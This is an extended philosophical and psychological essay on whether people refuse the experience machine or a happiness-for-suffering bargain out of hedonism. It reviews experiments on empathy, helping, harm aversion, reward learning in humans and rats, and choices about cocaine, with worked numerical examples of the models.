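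The encyclopedia objects that Silverstein needs psychological hedonism to be true, but the majority who refuse the machine look like counterexamples. He would have to say that people who consciously prefer the less pleasant life are unconsciously pursuing pleasure. The encyclopedia does accept that immediate feelings probably have some influence on choices. People put off going to the dentist even when they know they will be glad they went, and some may refuse the machine because climbing into the tank sounds frightening, despite Nozick's instructions about what to disregard.

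### Could the bliss last?

The machine and the bargain both promise happiness that lasts, but people get used to good things. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), asked why a learner might be built that way. They gave simulated learners a reward made up of three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task itself. Q is the learner's estimate of all the reward that will follow from its action, so r − Q captures the effect of expectation. The last part is a comparison with ρ (rho), the level the learner aspires to. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1.

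In many simulated environments, these learners learned faster and earned more task reward than learners that received only r, although they were less happy. Comparison led them to try new actions. They did badly when their aspirations rose too high or when the options were too similar. The simulations suggest why evolution might have made lasting satisfaction difficult, though they cannot show that human brains use this formula.

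Suppose the machine supplies r = 10 at every step, expectation and the task reward each have a weight of 0.5, and comparison has a weight of 0. With γ at 0.9, α at 0.5 and Q starting at 0, the first step gives f = 10. Q then rises to 5, so the second step gives f = 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5. The third gives 5.75, and f eventually settles at about 1.7, one sixth of r. This learner's bliss can last forever, but it will be much fainter than at the first step. To keep f at 10 forever, the machine would have to raise r to 60.

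Getting used to things doesn't by itself explain the refusals, because it happens outside the machine too. If ordinary life supplies r = 2, f settles at about 0.3, and the machine is still five times better. Comparison could make the machine worse than ordinary life. For example, expectation and comparison might each have a weight of 0.5, and the task reward a weight of zero. If her aspiration is 2 in ordinary life but the marvels of the machine raise it to 25, f settles at about 0.2 outside and −0.4 inside. Someone who foresaw this would maximise reward by refusing.

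Lasting bliss would be even harder to achieve if pleasure depended entirely on prediction error, because rewards would have to keep growing to keep the error positive. Nozick allowed users to program some uncertainty into their experiences, but once their expectations were accurate, good and bad surprises would cancel out on average. The machine could instead erase the user's expectations every night, so that each morning she was like the child tasting apple juice for the first time.

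Nozick thought most of us would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness, even if the total were the same. But the discounted sum is higher when happiness decreases. At γ = 0.9, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 have a discounted sum of 5.61, compared with 5.23 for 1, 2 and 3. Someone who refuses the machine because its pleasures would fade may therefore care a great deal about happiness without maximising this sum.

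### Disbelief in the offer

Someone who refuses because she doubts that the bliss would last, or because she expects the machine to break down, does not believe part of the offer, so step 2 of the argument is false of her. If the machine gives 10 units of pleasure a day when it works and −100 when it fails, and ordinary life gives 2, a pleasure maximiser should refuse if she thinks the chance of failure is above about 7 per cent.

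Such doubts are common. In Weijers's survey, 34 per cent of the students who refused Nozick's machine (about 22 of 66) gave reasons that contradicted the description, such as fear of a malfunction. Even if all of them would have accepted a machine they trusted, 44 of the 79 students, or 56 per cent, would still have refused. The true figure could be lower, because eight of the refusers gave no informative reason and, as Weijers acknowledges, people may not know their real reasons.

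Philosophers do not seem much better than other people at accepting the thought experiment's terms. According to the encyclopedia, Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored or embellished the description, compared with 39 per cent of other people. One philosopher gave as a reason that his or her girlfriend would be sad. The 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers asked only "Experience machine (would you enter?): yes or no?" The writer Richard Carrier complains that we can't tell what each respondent was imagining. Someone who answered no might have been thinking of the value of reality, a faulty machine or their children. The encyclopedia also notes that textbooks have long taught that one should refuse, which may also have influenced philosophers' answers.

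A person may also believe the description without it affecting how she feels. In Weijers's account of intuition, the brain produces a gut feeling by comparing a new situation with similar past experiences. Few people have felt bliss in a tank with electrodes on their heads, and the most similar experience they remember may be being in a hospital. So a person could expect the machine to bring her more pleasure and still recoil from it, much as the woman who has never tried cocaine can believe it would feel wonderful and not want it. Weijers's later wordings tell participants that they have already tried the machine and enjoyed it, but the participants still have no actual experience of it.

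## Whether people spare others to protect their own feelings

Someone who refuses the bargain because she cannot bear to picture the victim may want to spare the victim or only herself. Helping usually achieves both aims, so we can't tell from her help which one she has. Batson, at the University of Kansas, tried to separate the two by giving people an easier way than helping to stop feeling bad.

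### An easy exit

If a woman helps only to relieve her own distress, she should leave when she can, because leaving ends the distress and is easier for her than helping. If she wants the other person to be better off, leaving doesn't achieve that, so being able to leave easily should not make her less likely to help.

Batson expected people's reasons for sparing others to depend on whether they felt empathic concern or personal distress. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he describes empathic concern as an emotion, such as sympathy, felt for someone in need. Personal distress means being upset on one's own account, like a passer-by who feels sick at the sight of a road accident. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathic concern makes people want the other person's welfare for its own sake. He thought personal distress made them want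 only to relieve their own discomfort.

In 1981 Batson and four colleagues published an experiment with 44 female students. Each watched a recording that she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, taking a memory test while receiving electric shocks. Elaine clearly found the shocks hard to bear and explained that she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence as a child. The experimenter then asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

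Half of the observers expected to watch only two rounds of the test, so they could say no and go. The others knew they would have to watch all the remaining rounds if Elaine carried on. The researchers also showed each observer a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, which made her seem either very like the observer or very unlike her. They expected people to feel more sympathy for someone like themselves. The percentages who offered to take Elaine's place were:

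| | Easy exit | Difficult exit |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the observer | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the observer | 91% | 82% |

Each group had 11 women. When Elaine seemed unlike them, having an easy way to leave reduced the number of volunteers from seven to two. When she seemed like them, it made little difference, with ten volunteering when leaving was easy and nine when it was difficult.

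Similarity might affect more than sympathy, so the researchers tried to change the emotion itself in another experiment. They gave 48 women a dummy pill and described a false side effect. Women who believed that the pill caused warm, tender feelings attributed their sympathy to it and thought their own reaction to Elaine was mostly distress. Women who believed that it caused uneasiness attributed their distress to it and thought their own reaction was mostly sympathy. When leaving was easy, 33 per cent of the women who thought they were distressed offered to help, compared with 83 per cent of those who thought they were sympathetic. When leaving was difficult, 75 per cent of the first group and 58 per cent of the second offered to help.

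Miho Toi and Batson found much the same pattern in 1982 without using shocks. Students heard a recorded interview with Carol, who had broken both legs and needed someone's lecture notes. Some listened for technical details and others imagined how she felt. If Carol would be studying at home, 33 per cent of the technical listeners and 71 per cent of those imagining her feelings agreed to help. If she would be in their class every week, the figures were 76 and 81 per cent. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes this as the usual result: most people who feel empathy help however easily they could leave, while most who feel mainly distress help only if they can't get away.

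In an experiment published in 1983, Batson's group told observers that Elaine's shocks would be clearly painful. Even those who reported mostly sympathy now tended to leave when leaving was easy. Sympathy apparently gave them some concern for Elaine, but not enough to accept that much pain for her.

### Leaving without forgetting

Sympathetic observers may expect to keep thinking about Elaine all evening even if they leave the room, so leaving is not as easy an escape for them as for people who will soon forget her. They could therefore be helping her in order to protect their own feelings.

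In 2009 Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this explanation with a setup similar to the forgetting drug. They told some participants that a memory technique would soon erase what they had just learned about a student in trouble, and told others that it would strengthen the memory. Participants with high empathy still helped when they expected to forget. The study relied on participants believing in a technique that does not exist, and helping meant giving up much less than a lifetime of happiness. Even so, this is the closest anyone has come to testing whether people refuse the bargain to spare themselves bad memories.

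People may also help because they care what others think of them. Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues (1981), in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation*, proposed that any account of helping through empathy should include the possibility of being judged. Jim Fultz, Batson and others later asked students to spend time with a lonely young woman, and ensured that neither she nor the experimenter would learn who had declined. Students who had imagined her feelings still offered more time than those who had not. This counts against the idea that people help only when someone might find out. It doesn't rule out Byrnes's approval reward, because students can imagine being admired even if nobody knows what they did.

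### Repairing one's mood

In 1987 the social psychologist Robert Cialdini and five colleagues offered a different selfish explanation. Feeling sympathy for Elaine makes people sad, and most of us have learned since childhood that helping cheers us up. Observers who leave no longer have to watch her being shocked, but they are still sad, so they may help even when they are free to leave.

They tested this with another dummy pill. Some participants believed it would hold their mood fixed for a while, so that nothing they did could make them feel better. If people help out of concern for Elaine, this belief should make no difference. But sympathetic participants who thought their mood was fixed helped less than those who thought it could still change.

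Batson and six colleagues replied in 1989. They told some participants that they would soon watch a film that would make them happy, whereas the earlier experiment had told people that their mood could not improve. Someone who helps in order to cheer herself up should be less likely to help if she expects the film to do that. But sympathetic participants offered to help about as often whether or not they expected to see it. The two experiments seem to conflict, and the pill may have done more than remove the prospect of a better mood. Being told that a drug would keep their mood from changing could easily have distracted participants from Elaine.

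Batson's group had already asked whether people help for the satisfaction of being the one who helped. In a 1988 experiment, some participants expected to save someone from shocks and then learned, before they could act, that the shocks had been cancelled. Those who felt a lot of empathy were as pleased by this as by preventing the shocks. A hedonist can point out that they were pleased in both cases. Butler would answer that they were pleased because they had wanted the other person to be spared.

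Mood repair would be a poor explanation for refusing the bargain. Someone who only wanted to stop being sad should accept it, because it would bring a lifetime of good moods, far more than one decent act could.

### How well the findings have held up

In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) reviewed ten years of these experiments and argued that people sometimes help for selfish reasons and sometimes for unselfish ones. Cialdini continued to look for a selfish motive that the experiments had missed.

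Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (*Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship When One Into One Equals Oneness*, 1997) suggested that people who feel close to someone see part of themselves in that person. Helping a sister may then be partly a way of helping oneself. In their studies, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once they took this feeling of "oneness" into account. The same year, Batson's group published experiments that gave evidence against this explanation. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (*Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*) replied that a proper test must measure all the plausible selfish motives and then see whether empathy still predicts helping. Maner, Luce and colleagues (*The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*) ran such a test and found that empathy did not predict helping once they took oneness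 and sadness into account.

These statistical controls are harder to interpret than the easy exit. Someone who cares about Elaine will probably also feel sad for her and close to her, so if sadness predicts helping as well as concern does, the sadness may be a good measure of the concern. Oneness isn't obviously selfish either, because a mother who feels that her son is part of her still has to want something for him before she will get up at night to help him.

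In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues published *Digital altruists*, a much larger, preregistered online test. Telling people to imagine another person's feelings did not clearly increase their concern, but telling them to stay objective reduced it. This suggests that many of the older experiments had suppressed sympathy in one group instead of creating it in the other. Concern also predicted how good people's help was, while sadness and a sense of oneness with the other person did not.

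Studies have fairly reliably linked empathic concern to helping. They have also repeatedly found that sympathetic people help even when they could easily leave, though often in small groups of American students. This is good evidence that sympathetic people are not just trying to escape their own distress. The evidence against subtler selfish motives is weaker, and none of it rules out Garson's reinforcement hedonism, since the thought of Elaine being safe may be pleasant.

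### Paying to spare a stranger

Batson's experiment ended once participants had offered to take someone's place, so they never had to follow through. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) used real money and real shocks. Participants repeatedly chose between a larger sum with more shocks and a smaller sum with fewer. The money was always for them, but the shocks went either to them or to an anonymous stranger. In some choices they could pay to reduce the number of shocks, and in others they could profit by increasing it.

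Most people gave up more money to reduce the stranger's pain than to reduce their own. The researchers call this hyperaltruism. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, a later review, explains that the model which fitted best had separate measures of aversion to harming oneself and harming others. At its core is the difference in value between the more harmful option and the less harmful one:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

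Here Δm is the extra money and Δs the number of extra shocks. The parameter κ (kappa) lies between 0 and 1 and measures aversion to harm. It takes one value, κ(self), when the participant will receive the shocks, and another, κ(other), when the stranger will. Someone with κ at 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny, and someone with κ at 1 would not accept a single shock for any sum. The probability of choosing the more harmful option is

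P = 1/(1 + e^(−γΔV)),

where γ now measures how consistently she follows these values and has nothing to do with discounting.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman's κ(self) is 0.3 and her κ(other) is 0.4, and she can earn an extra £5 for ten extra shocks. If the shocks are for her, ΔV = 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5. If they are for a stranger, ΔV = 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. With γ at 1, she takes the money 62 per cent of the time in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. She is indifferent when the money per shock equals κ/(1 − κ), which is about 43p for a shock to herself and 67p for a shock to the stranger.

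A hedonist has to say that shocking a stranger would be more unpleasant for this woman than being shocked herself. That is possible, especially if the shocks are mild and she hates the thought of being to blame. She may also be careful because she knows how much a shock hurts her but can only guess how much it hurts someone else. Her higher price would then reflect that uncertainty, and she might care no more about the stranger's pain than about her own.

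The model also limits the woman's concern, so she will usually accept an offer of 70p a shock. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version with imaginary shocks and money. Participants chose the less harmful option in 46 per cent of trials when the shocks were for someone else and in 37 per cent when the shocks were for themselves. But they still chose the more harmful option for the other person in more than half of the trials.

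People may also be kinder in imagined choices than in real ones. *What we say and what we do* compares real and imagined choices between money and sparing another person pain. The researchers expected survey respondents to predict that people would be kinder when the stakes were real, but they expected real money to make people more selfish. Real choices were much more selfish than imagined ones, though the imagined choices moved closer to the real ones when participants received more detail about the situation. So some people who say they would refuse the bargain would presumably accept it if the offer were real.

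Experiments with real choices also have a weakness. Participants may doubt that the stranger exists, and those who do can take the money without believing that they are hurting anyone. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* describes a typical version of the task, in which the stranger was an actor. The researchers promised participants that their choices would be secret and that one of them, picked at random, would take effect.

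Who gets the money also matters. *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money* compares money earned by shocking oneself with money earned by shocking someone else. In one of the studies, half of the money went to a charity for children with cancer. Participants were more willing to shock another person to earn money for the charity than for themselves, which fits the suggestion that Alyosha's refusal to buy happiness for everyone differs from refusing to buy it for oneself. Who was shocked also changed how much weight participants gave to the amounts of money and pain, rather than adding a flat reluctance to every deal. This is some evidence against describing refusal as a fixed penalty on any deal over someone's suffering, at least when the suffering is a few shocks.

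### More for oneself overall

Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, pointed out that Crockett's participants never had the chance to suffer for someone else's gain. They offered 63 people combinations of money and shocks under four conditions. In the first, the participant got both the money and the shocks, and in the second, a stranger got both. In the third, the participant got the money and the stranger got the shocks, as in the bargain. In the fourth, the participant got the shocks and the stranger got the money.

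Participants accepted fewer offers to profit from a stranger's suffering than from their own, as Crockett found. But they accepted the fewest offers when they would suffer for the stranger's profit. Overall, they ended up with more money and fewer shocks than the stranger.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. A man considers three sets of 100 offers that exchange shocks for money. He accepts 60 when he gets both the money and the shocks, 50 when he gets the money and a stranger gets the shocks, and 35 when the stranger gets the money and he gets the shocks. The drop from 60 to 50 is hyperaltruism, because he is more reluctant to hurt a stranger than himself for his own profit. But he is much more reluctant to be hurt for a stranger's profit, so across the last two sets he gets the money 50 times and the shocks 35 times, while the stranger gets the money 35 times and the shocks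 50 times.

Batson's observers behaved similarly when Elaine's shocks became clearly painful. People's willingness to give something up for a stranger seems to depend heavily on whether it is money or comfort. In the bargain, the woman would have to give up happiness, which is not quite money or comfort.

Volz and colleagues also estimated how much harm counted relative to money. The ratio was below 1 when participants got both, about 1 when the stranger got the shocks, whoever got the money, and well above 1 when participants suffered for the stranger's gain. A single set of four weights, for one's own money, one's own pain, the stranger's money and the stranger's pain, can't produce these figures. With fixed weights,

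(own pain/own money) × (stranger's pain/stranger's money) = (stranger's pain/own money) × (own pain/stranger's money),

because the same weights appear on both sides. The measured ratios give less than 1 on the left and more than 1 on the right. These are averages, and the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the stranger's money counted for less when participants had to pay for it in pain, or that their own pain counted for more.

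People who gave up a lot of money to spare the stranger were also no more willing than others to take a shock for the stranger's benefit. Volz and colleagues suggest that the brain may handle reward and harm separately, and that sharing the results of a hunt and avoiding injury in a fight were very different problems for our ancestors. If they are right, a person's refusal of the bargain may be a poor guide to whether she would suffer for anyone.

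### Learning to keep others from harm

Crockett's participants could see the number of shocks before choosing. In ordinary life, people often have to find out what hurts others, and researchers have fitted reinforcement learning models to how they do so.

Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *When Implicit Prosociality Trumps Selfishness*, asked 96 young men to choose between two abstract symbols. One led to a painful shock 30 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent of the time, and the men had to learn which was which. In some blocks they received the shocks themselves, and in others a man sitting beside the brain scanner supposedly did, though he was an actor and received none. No money was involved, so protecting him required only attention.

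Participants made the best available choice in about 79 per cent of trials, and they did slightly better for the other man. By the fitted model, a typical participant chose best about 81 per cent of the time for the other and 78 per cent of the time for himself. The learning model updates the value of the chosen symbol by the rule that the child followed with her juice, without the term for future value:

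V ← V + α(R − V),

where R is 1 for a painless outcome and 0 for a painful one. The average learning rate was 0.37 after a painless outcome and 0.14 after a painful one, so a symbol with a value of 0.5 would rise to about 0.69 or fall to 0.43. These rates did not depend on who received the shock.

On average, participants learned no faster for the other man than for themselves, but they acted more consistently on what they had learned. The parameter β, which measures how closely choices follow the learned values, averaged 4.73 when they chose for themselves and 5.53 when they chose for the other man. If one symbol's value was higher by 0.2, a participant with these averages would choose it 72 per cent of the time for himself and 75 per cent of the time for the other man.

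A questionnaire gave mixed evidence about whose feelings mattered. The advantage when choosing for the other person was larger in men who said they easily caught other people's emotions, and smaller in men who said they became upset by other people's problems. The smaller advantage fits Batson's view that distress is a poor guide to helping, while the larger one suggests that sharing a victim's feelings can make people more careful. The researchers did not test women or older people, so these findings may not apply to them.

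Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, asked whether people protect others by habit or by planning. The 36 participants first chose one of two pictures. Each picture usually led to one of two coloured zones and occasionally to the other. Once in a zone, participants chose a box that might deliver a shock to them or to a stranger.

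Suppose the left picture leads to the blue zone 70 per cent of the time. A woman picks it, happens to land in the yellow zone, and the stranger gets a shock. If she is a model-free learner, she avoids the left picture next time because it came before the pain. If she is a model-based learner, she works out that yellow is the dangerous zone and that the right picture usually leads there, so she picks the left one again.

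People used both kinds of learning, but they were more model-free when protecting the stranger than when protecting themselves. In particular, they were quicker to abandon a choice after it had hurt the stranger, even when landing in that zone had been a fluke. The model that fitted best combined the two values:

Q = ωQ(model-based) + (1 − ω)Q(model-free)

The weight ω was lower for the stranger. The model had four other parameters: separate learning rates for painful and painless outcomes, a measure of randomness, and a tendency to repeat the last choice, which also differed between self and stranger.

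This result makes it unlikely that people in such tasks spare others mainly because they forecast their own guilt. A habit of avoiding whatever came before someone's pain doesn't require a model of what will happen, as a forecast would. The result fits Turner's and Byrnes's accounts better, since neither requires a forecast. But it doesn't show that participants cared about the stranger for the stranger's own sake, because the stranger's pain may have changed these habits by being unpleasant to cause.

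### When one's own gain hurts someone

Unlike the two learning experiments, a study published by researchers in Amsterdam in 2023 set the participant's interests against the other person's. Participants chose between two symbols. One usually brought them more money and gave another person a painful shock, while the other usually brought less money and a painless shock. Participants had to learn this by trial and error, watching videos of a face that winced or stayed calm. The shocks to the other person were not real, but most participants seem to have believed they were.

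Of 79 people tested online, 29 came to prefer the considerate symbol, 24 came to prefer the lucrative one, and 26 showed no clear preference. In the laboratory, 13 of 27 people preferred the considerate symbol and only 3 the lucrative one. People in the laboratory believed the shocks were happening as they watched, and an experimenter was nearby, so either concern for the victim or concern about the experimenter's opinion could explain the difference.

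The researchers wanted to know whether people learn one overall value for each symbol or keep track of money and pain separately. Let M be +1 for a lot of money and −1 for a little, S be +1 for a painless shock and −1 for a painful one, and w be the weight a person gives to money. In the single-sum model, she learns one value:

V ← V + α[wM + (1 − w)S − V]

In the separate model, she learns one value for money and one for shocks:

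V(money) ← V(money) + α[wM − V(money)]

V(shock) ← V(shock) + α[(1 − w)S − V(shock)]

The models predict nearly the same choices as long as both the money and the shocks continue. To tell the models apart, the researchers sometimes announced after ten trials that there would be no more money, or no more shocks, and looked at the next choice.

Each symbol has its usual effects 80 per cent of the time, so after many trials a man whose w is 0.9 would give the lucrative symbol a single value of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the considerate one −0.48. If he had learned only these combined values, he would go on choosing the lucrative symbol when the money stopped, hurting the other person without earning anything. If he had learned separate values for money and harm, he would compare −0.06 with +0.06 and slightly prefer the considerate symbol. Participants who had been pursuing money behaved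 almost exactly as separate values predict, and their considerate choices rose to just above half.

People seem to learn less about whichever outcome matters less to them, and their own reports of the probabilities showed the same bias. A third model, in which people learn about money and pain equally well and apply their preferences only when they choose, predicted a much bigger switch than people made. Someone who cares mostly about money still notices that one symbol hurts the other person, but learns it less thoroughly.

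Learning is better modelled by treating self-gain and others' harm as separate quantities than by combining them into one sum, but the winning model still adds them up when the person chooses. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore describe each choice with a single number, though that number would poorly describe what the person had learned. The experiment's design may also have encouraged people to keep the two apart, since participants were warned that either might stop and some were asked to report both probabilities.

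The weights did predict behaviour in another task, in which participants in the laboratory could give up part of €6 to make someone's next shock weaker. Those with a lower w gave up more, while standard questionnaires about empathy and money did not predict the amount. This is a step towards the separate measure of concern that Byrnes's theory needs, although the weight still comes from other choices rather than from a person's feelings or brain.

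### What activity in reward regions can show

Brain scans might seem to offer such a measure. Lengersdorff and colleagues scanned men's ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is active when people compare options. Activity there rose with the difference in value between the symbol a man chose and the other one. On average, it rose equally for shocks to himself and shocks to the other man. In the Amsterdam study, a pattern of brain activity typical of receiving rewards appeared both when participants won more money than expected and when the other person's shock was milder than expected.

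The scans suggest that another person's relief can enter the same process of valuation as one's own money. A hedonist may conclude that people spare others because it is rewarding, but we would expect activity in reward regions whenever someone gets what she wants, including when she wants a stranger to be safe. Butler made the same point about pleasure, and it applies more strongly to the scans because activity in these regions may reflect learning or comparison rather than pleasure.

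In the Amsterdam study, brain areas that respond to the sight of pain reacted to unexpectedly painful shocks about as strongly in people who chose the money as in people who chose to spare the other person. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex differed more with people's preferences. People who profit from harm may therefore notice the victim's pain as much as anyone but give it less weight, like the woman who understands how much the victim would suffer and doesn't mind. However, the researchers scanned only 25 people, so they could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

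Volz and colleagues describe other work by Crockett, which found that part of the prefrontal cortex tracks profit from hurting others but not from hurting oneself. Connections between this area and deeper reward areas were associated with a weaker response to the money. So harming someone may be unpleasant and also make the money less attractive. A woman offered the bargain would then find the happy years spoiled when she pictured them, much as James described.

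To show that people spare others because it feels good, researchers would have to remove the feeling and see whether they stop. Cialdini tried to do this with a pill, but a brain scan can't do it because it only records brain activity.

### Monkeys and rats

Animals don't try to make a good impression on psychologists, and they aren't taught that selfishness is wrong. If they spare one another even when doing so leaves them worse off, the tendency probably doesn't depend on moral teaching.

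In 1964 Jules Masserman and two colleagues trained 15 rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food. They then set up one chain so that pulling it shocked another monkey in full view. Ten monkeys came to prefer the other chain, although it brought only half as much food. Of the other five, one stopped pulling either chain for 5 days and another for 12. Monkeys were more likely to go hungry if they knew the victim or had received shocks themselves.

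The effect of past shocks suggests a simpler explanation than concern for the victim. A monkey that has been shocked may have learned to fear another monkey's screams, and pulling the other chain stops them. Even a monkey that isn't afraid could find the noise and thrashing unpleasant. In 1963, Lavery and Foley found that rats would press a lever to turn off recordings of other rats squealing, but pressed even more to turn off white noise, which concern for another rat can't explain.

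Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues published a more careful experiment in 2020. A rat could press either of two levers for the same amount of food. Once it preferred one, the researchers made that lever also shock the feet of a rat next door. On average, the rats then used the lever less, whether or not they knew their neighbour. Some changed a great deal and others hardly at all. The effect was again stronger in rats that had been shocked before.

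Like Crockett's participants, the rats behaved as though a large enough reward could outweigh another's pain. They still moved away from the harmful lever when it gave twice as many pellets as the harmless one, but not when it gave three times as many. If the harmless lever gives one pellet and avoiding a neighbour's shock is worth c pellets to a rat, then 2 − c must be less than 1 and 3 − c must be at least 1, so c lies somewhere between one and two pellets.

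The rats became less averse to harming a neighbour when the researchers used a drug to switch off the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area that rats need to catch fear from one another. They could still change levers for other reasons, so the drug had not simply made them inflexible. This is fairly strong evidence that rats spare others because the victim's distress distresses them. The paper's title, *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, likewise describes harm to others as something rats act to avoid, without crediting them with concern for the victim. The result is also what Byrnes would expect if rats, which choose company over drugs in some experiments, have an inborn reward that depends on others' feelings.

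At the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson praised studies in which chimpanzees helped people and one another, but said they had not systematically ruled out selfish motives. He thought much of the helping by apes and small children probably did not come from empathy, and that it might not be altruistic or might have some other altruistic source.

His test would also work on rats. A rat could easily end its own distress if a door led to a quiet room where it could neither hear nor smell its neighbour. If it went through and kept pressing the harmful lever on the other side, its earlier kindness would look like an attempt to relieve that distress. The women who thought Elaine was like them could also leave, but ten out of eleven stayed to take her place.

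## What choices about cocaine and brain stimulation show

The people in Batson's and Crockett's experiments already knew what pain and money were like. But many people have to decide about cocaine before they have tried it, and hardly anyone has had the brain's reward areas electrically stimulated. In both cases we can compare people's choices before and after their first experience, and the views of the two refusals predict different results.

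### Before and after the first dose

Suppose a woman always chooses what she believes will bring her the most reward. If she correctly believes that cocaine would feel wonderful and have no bad consequences, she should want it before she has ever tried it. The first dose should not change how much she wants it, because it only confirms what she expected. If she instead expects later losses that outweigh the high, she should decline, both before trying it and after a dose that goes as expected. Hedonists who think people choose their most pleasant future have to make the same predictions.

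Byrnes predicts that a woman who turned down a first offer of cocaine would accept a second after one dose, even if she had been right about the drug all along. In the earlier example, the dose raised the value of taking cocaine from −5 to 47.5. Turner likewise expects a dose to strengthen whatever led to it, which is a reason not to start. Hedonists who think people choose the plan that is most pleasant to contemplate can accept either result, since a vivid memory may make the thought of cocaine more attractive. A defender of the reward hypothesis can also choose reward values that fit either result.

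The most informative case would be a person who accurately predicted how a cocaine high would feel, declined it, later took cocaine anyway and then wanted more. Researchers can hardly give cocaine to people who have never used it to find such a person, so the evidence on humans comes from surveys, interviews and experiments with existing users.

### How many users become dependent

About 10 to 15 per cent of people who start by snorting cocaine become dependent, according to teaching material from Oxford University Press. Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, cite similar figures from population surveys. About 12 to 16 per cent of people aged 15 to 54 who had ever tried cocaine became addicted, and 4 to 16 per cent of recent users became addicted within two years of starting.

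A first dose of cocaine does not usually lead to addiction. This is compatible with Byrnes's prediction, because someone can accept cocaine at several parties without becoming dependent on it. Whether they take it again also depends heavily on the size of the first reward. If that reward is 20 instead of 100, the prediction error is 25 and the value of taking cocaine rises from −5 to 7.5. They would then prefer it to going home, which is worth 0, but not to an evening with a friend, which is worth 10. To test Byrnes's prediction, we would need to know how many first-time users accept the next offer, and how many of them had expected to.

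The best-known evidence about heavy use comes from heroin. Lee Robins and her colleagues followed American soldiers who had used it regularly in Vietnam, some of whom had become physically dependent. About 90 per cent stopped when they came home. Unlike the woman who has never tried cocaine, they knew how heroin felt. Cantin and colleagues suggest that the soldiers had taken it because they had little else to enjoy. A learner's values also depend on the situation. A man who learned to value heroin in a barracks in Vietnam may feel much less drawn to it in his parents' kitchen, where he has never taken it and would not know whom to ask for it.

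### Why people say they decline

Interviews about ecstasy suggest why people turn down a drug they expect others to enjoy. Some non-users in *Careers in ecstasy use* feared its immediate effects, health damage and addiction. Others seemed to follow a strict moral principle without weighing the consequences, and some said they could enjoy themselves without the drug. Comis and Noto (2012), in *Reasons for not using ecstasy*, interviewed 53 people in Brazil, 23 of whom had never used it. The non-users mentioned fear of its effects as well as moral, family and religious objections.

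Students in *How to prevent alcohol and illicit drug use among students* gave a wider range of reasons for avoiding alcohol or drugs, including sport, schoolwork, their parents' influence and the wish to stay in control, and some were not interested. A review, *Socioeconomic and psychosocial determinants of substance misuse*, mentions a survey in which the main deterrents for young people were the risk of harm and personal disapproval.

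Any theory of reward can explain why people refuse the drug out of fear, so the argument against reward maximisation depends on people who would still decline if it were free, legal and harmless. Those who object on principle probably would, as would some who are not interested.

But a student could be uninterested in ecstasy for either of two reasons. She may think it would feel marvellous and still not care, as Byrnes and Turner would expect. Or she may think it would add little to a party she already enjoys, in which case her refusal is no evidence against reward maximisation. An interviewer could find out which by asking first how good she thinks the drug would feel, and then whether she would take a safe version. Hindriks and Douven came close to asking the second question with their pill, which many of their participants declined.

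Refusing drugs on principle rules out the simple theory that a person chooses by comparing how good the two evenings would feel. Byrnes could still attribute the refusal to approval reward, and a hedonist could say that the person refuses because she finds the thought of taking drugs unpleasant.

### Choosing between cocaine and money

Some experiments offer real cocaine to people who already use it. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation of Medial Prefrontal and Cingulate Cortices Reduces Cocaine Self-Administration* describes a typical session. Volunteers first smoke a free dose so they know what is on offer. They then choose nine times between another dose and $5, and must press a key repeatedly to get whichever they chose.

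The results depend heavily on who is choosing. In a 1994 experiment described by Oxford University Press, Stephen Higgins and colleagues found that occasional users typically took $2 instead of snorting up to 100 milligrams of cocaine. In 2003, Eric Collins and colleagues offered regular crack smokers a choice between a $5 shopping voucher and a dose they had already sampled. The smokers almost never chose the dose when it contained no cocaine, and almost always chose it when it contained 25 or 50 milligrams, the amounts that also gave them the strongest highs.

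Surprisingly, $2 was enough for the occasional users. They had all taken cocaine before, so Byrnes can't explain their choice by saying that the drug had not yet changed their values. Perhaps it had changed them only a little. Or perhaps people value cocaine much less in a laboratory on a weekday than at a party, which would again mean that how much they value it depends on the situation.

The crack smokers chose cocaine more often when the dose was higher. The review *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* takes such sensitivity to dose as a sign that addicted people pursue the drug as a goal rather than from habit. A reward forecaster would behave this way, but so would someone whose value function had already learned what each dose was worth. Addiction doesn't make choosing cocaine inevitable. In *Choosing Money over Drugs*, Wesley, Lohrenz and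 colleagues (2014) studied chronic users who met the criteria for addiction and could still choose money when cocaine was on offer.

*The Impact of Disulfiram Treatment on the Reinforcing Effects of Cocaine* reports that 17 dependent users chose cocaine more often when taking disulfiram, a drug some people use to stop drinking, than when taking a placebo. On disulfiram, they also chose more infusions of plain salt water and took less money, so it is hard to say that disulfiram made cocaine itself more attractive.

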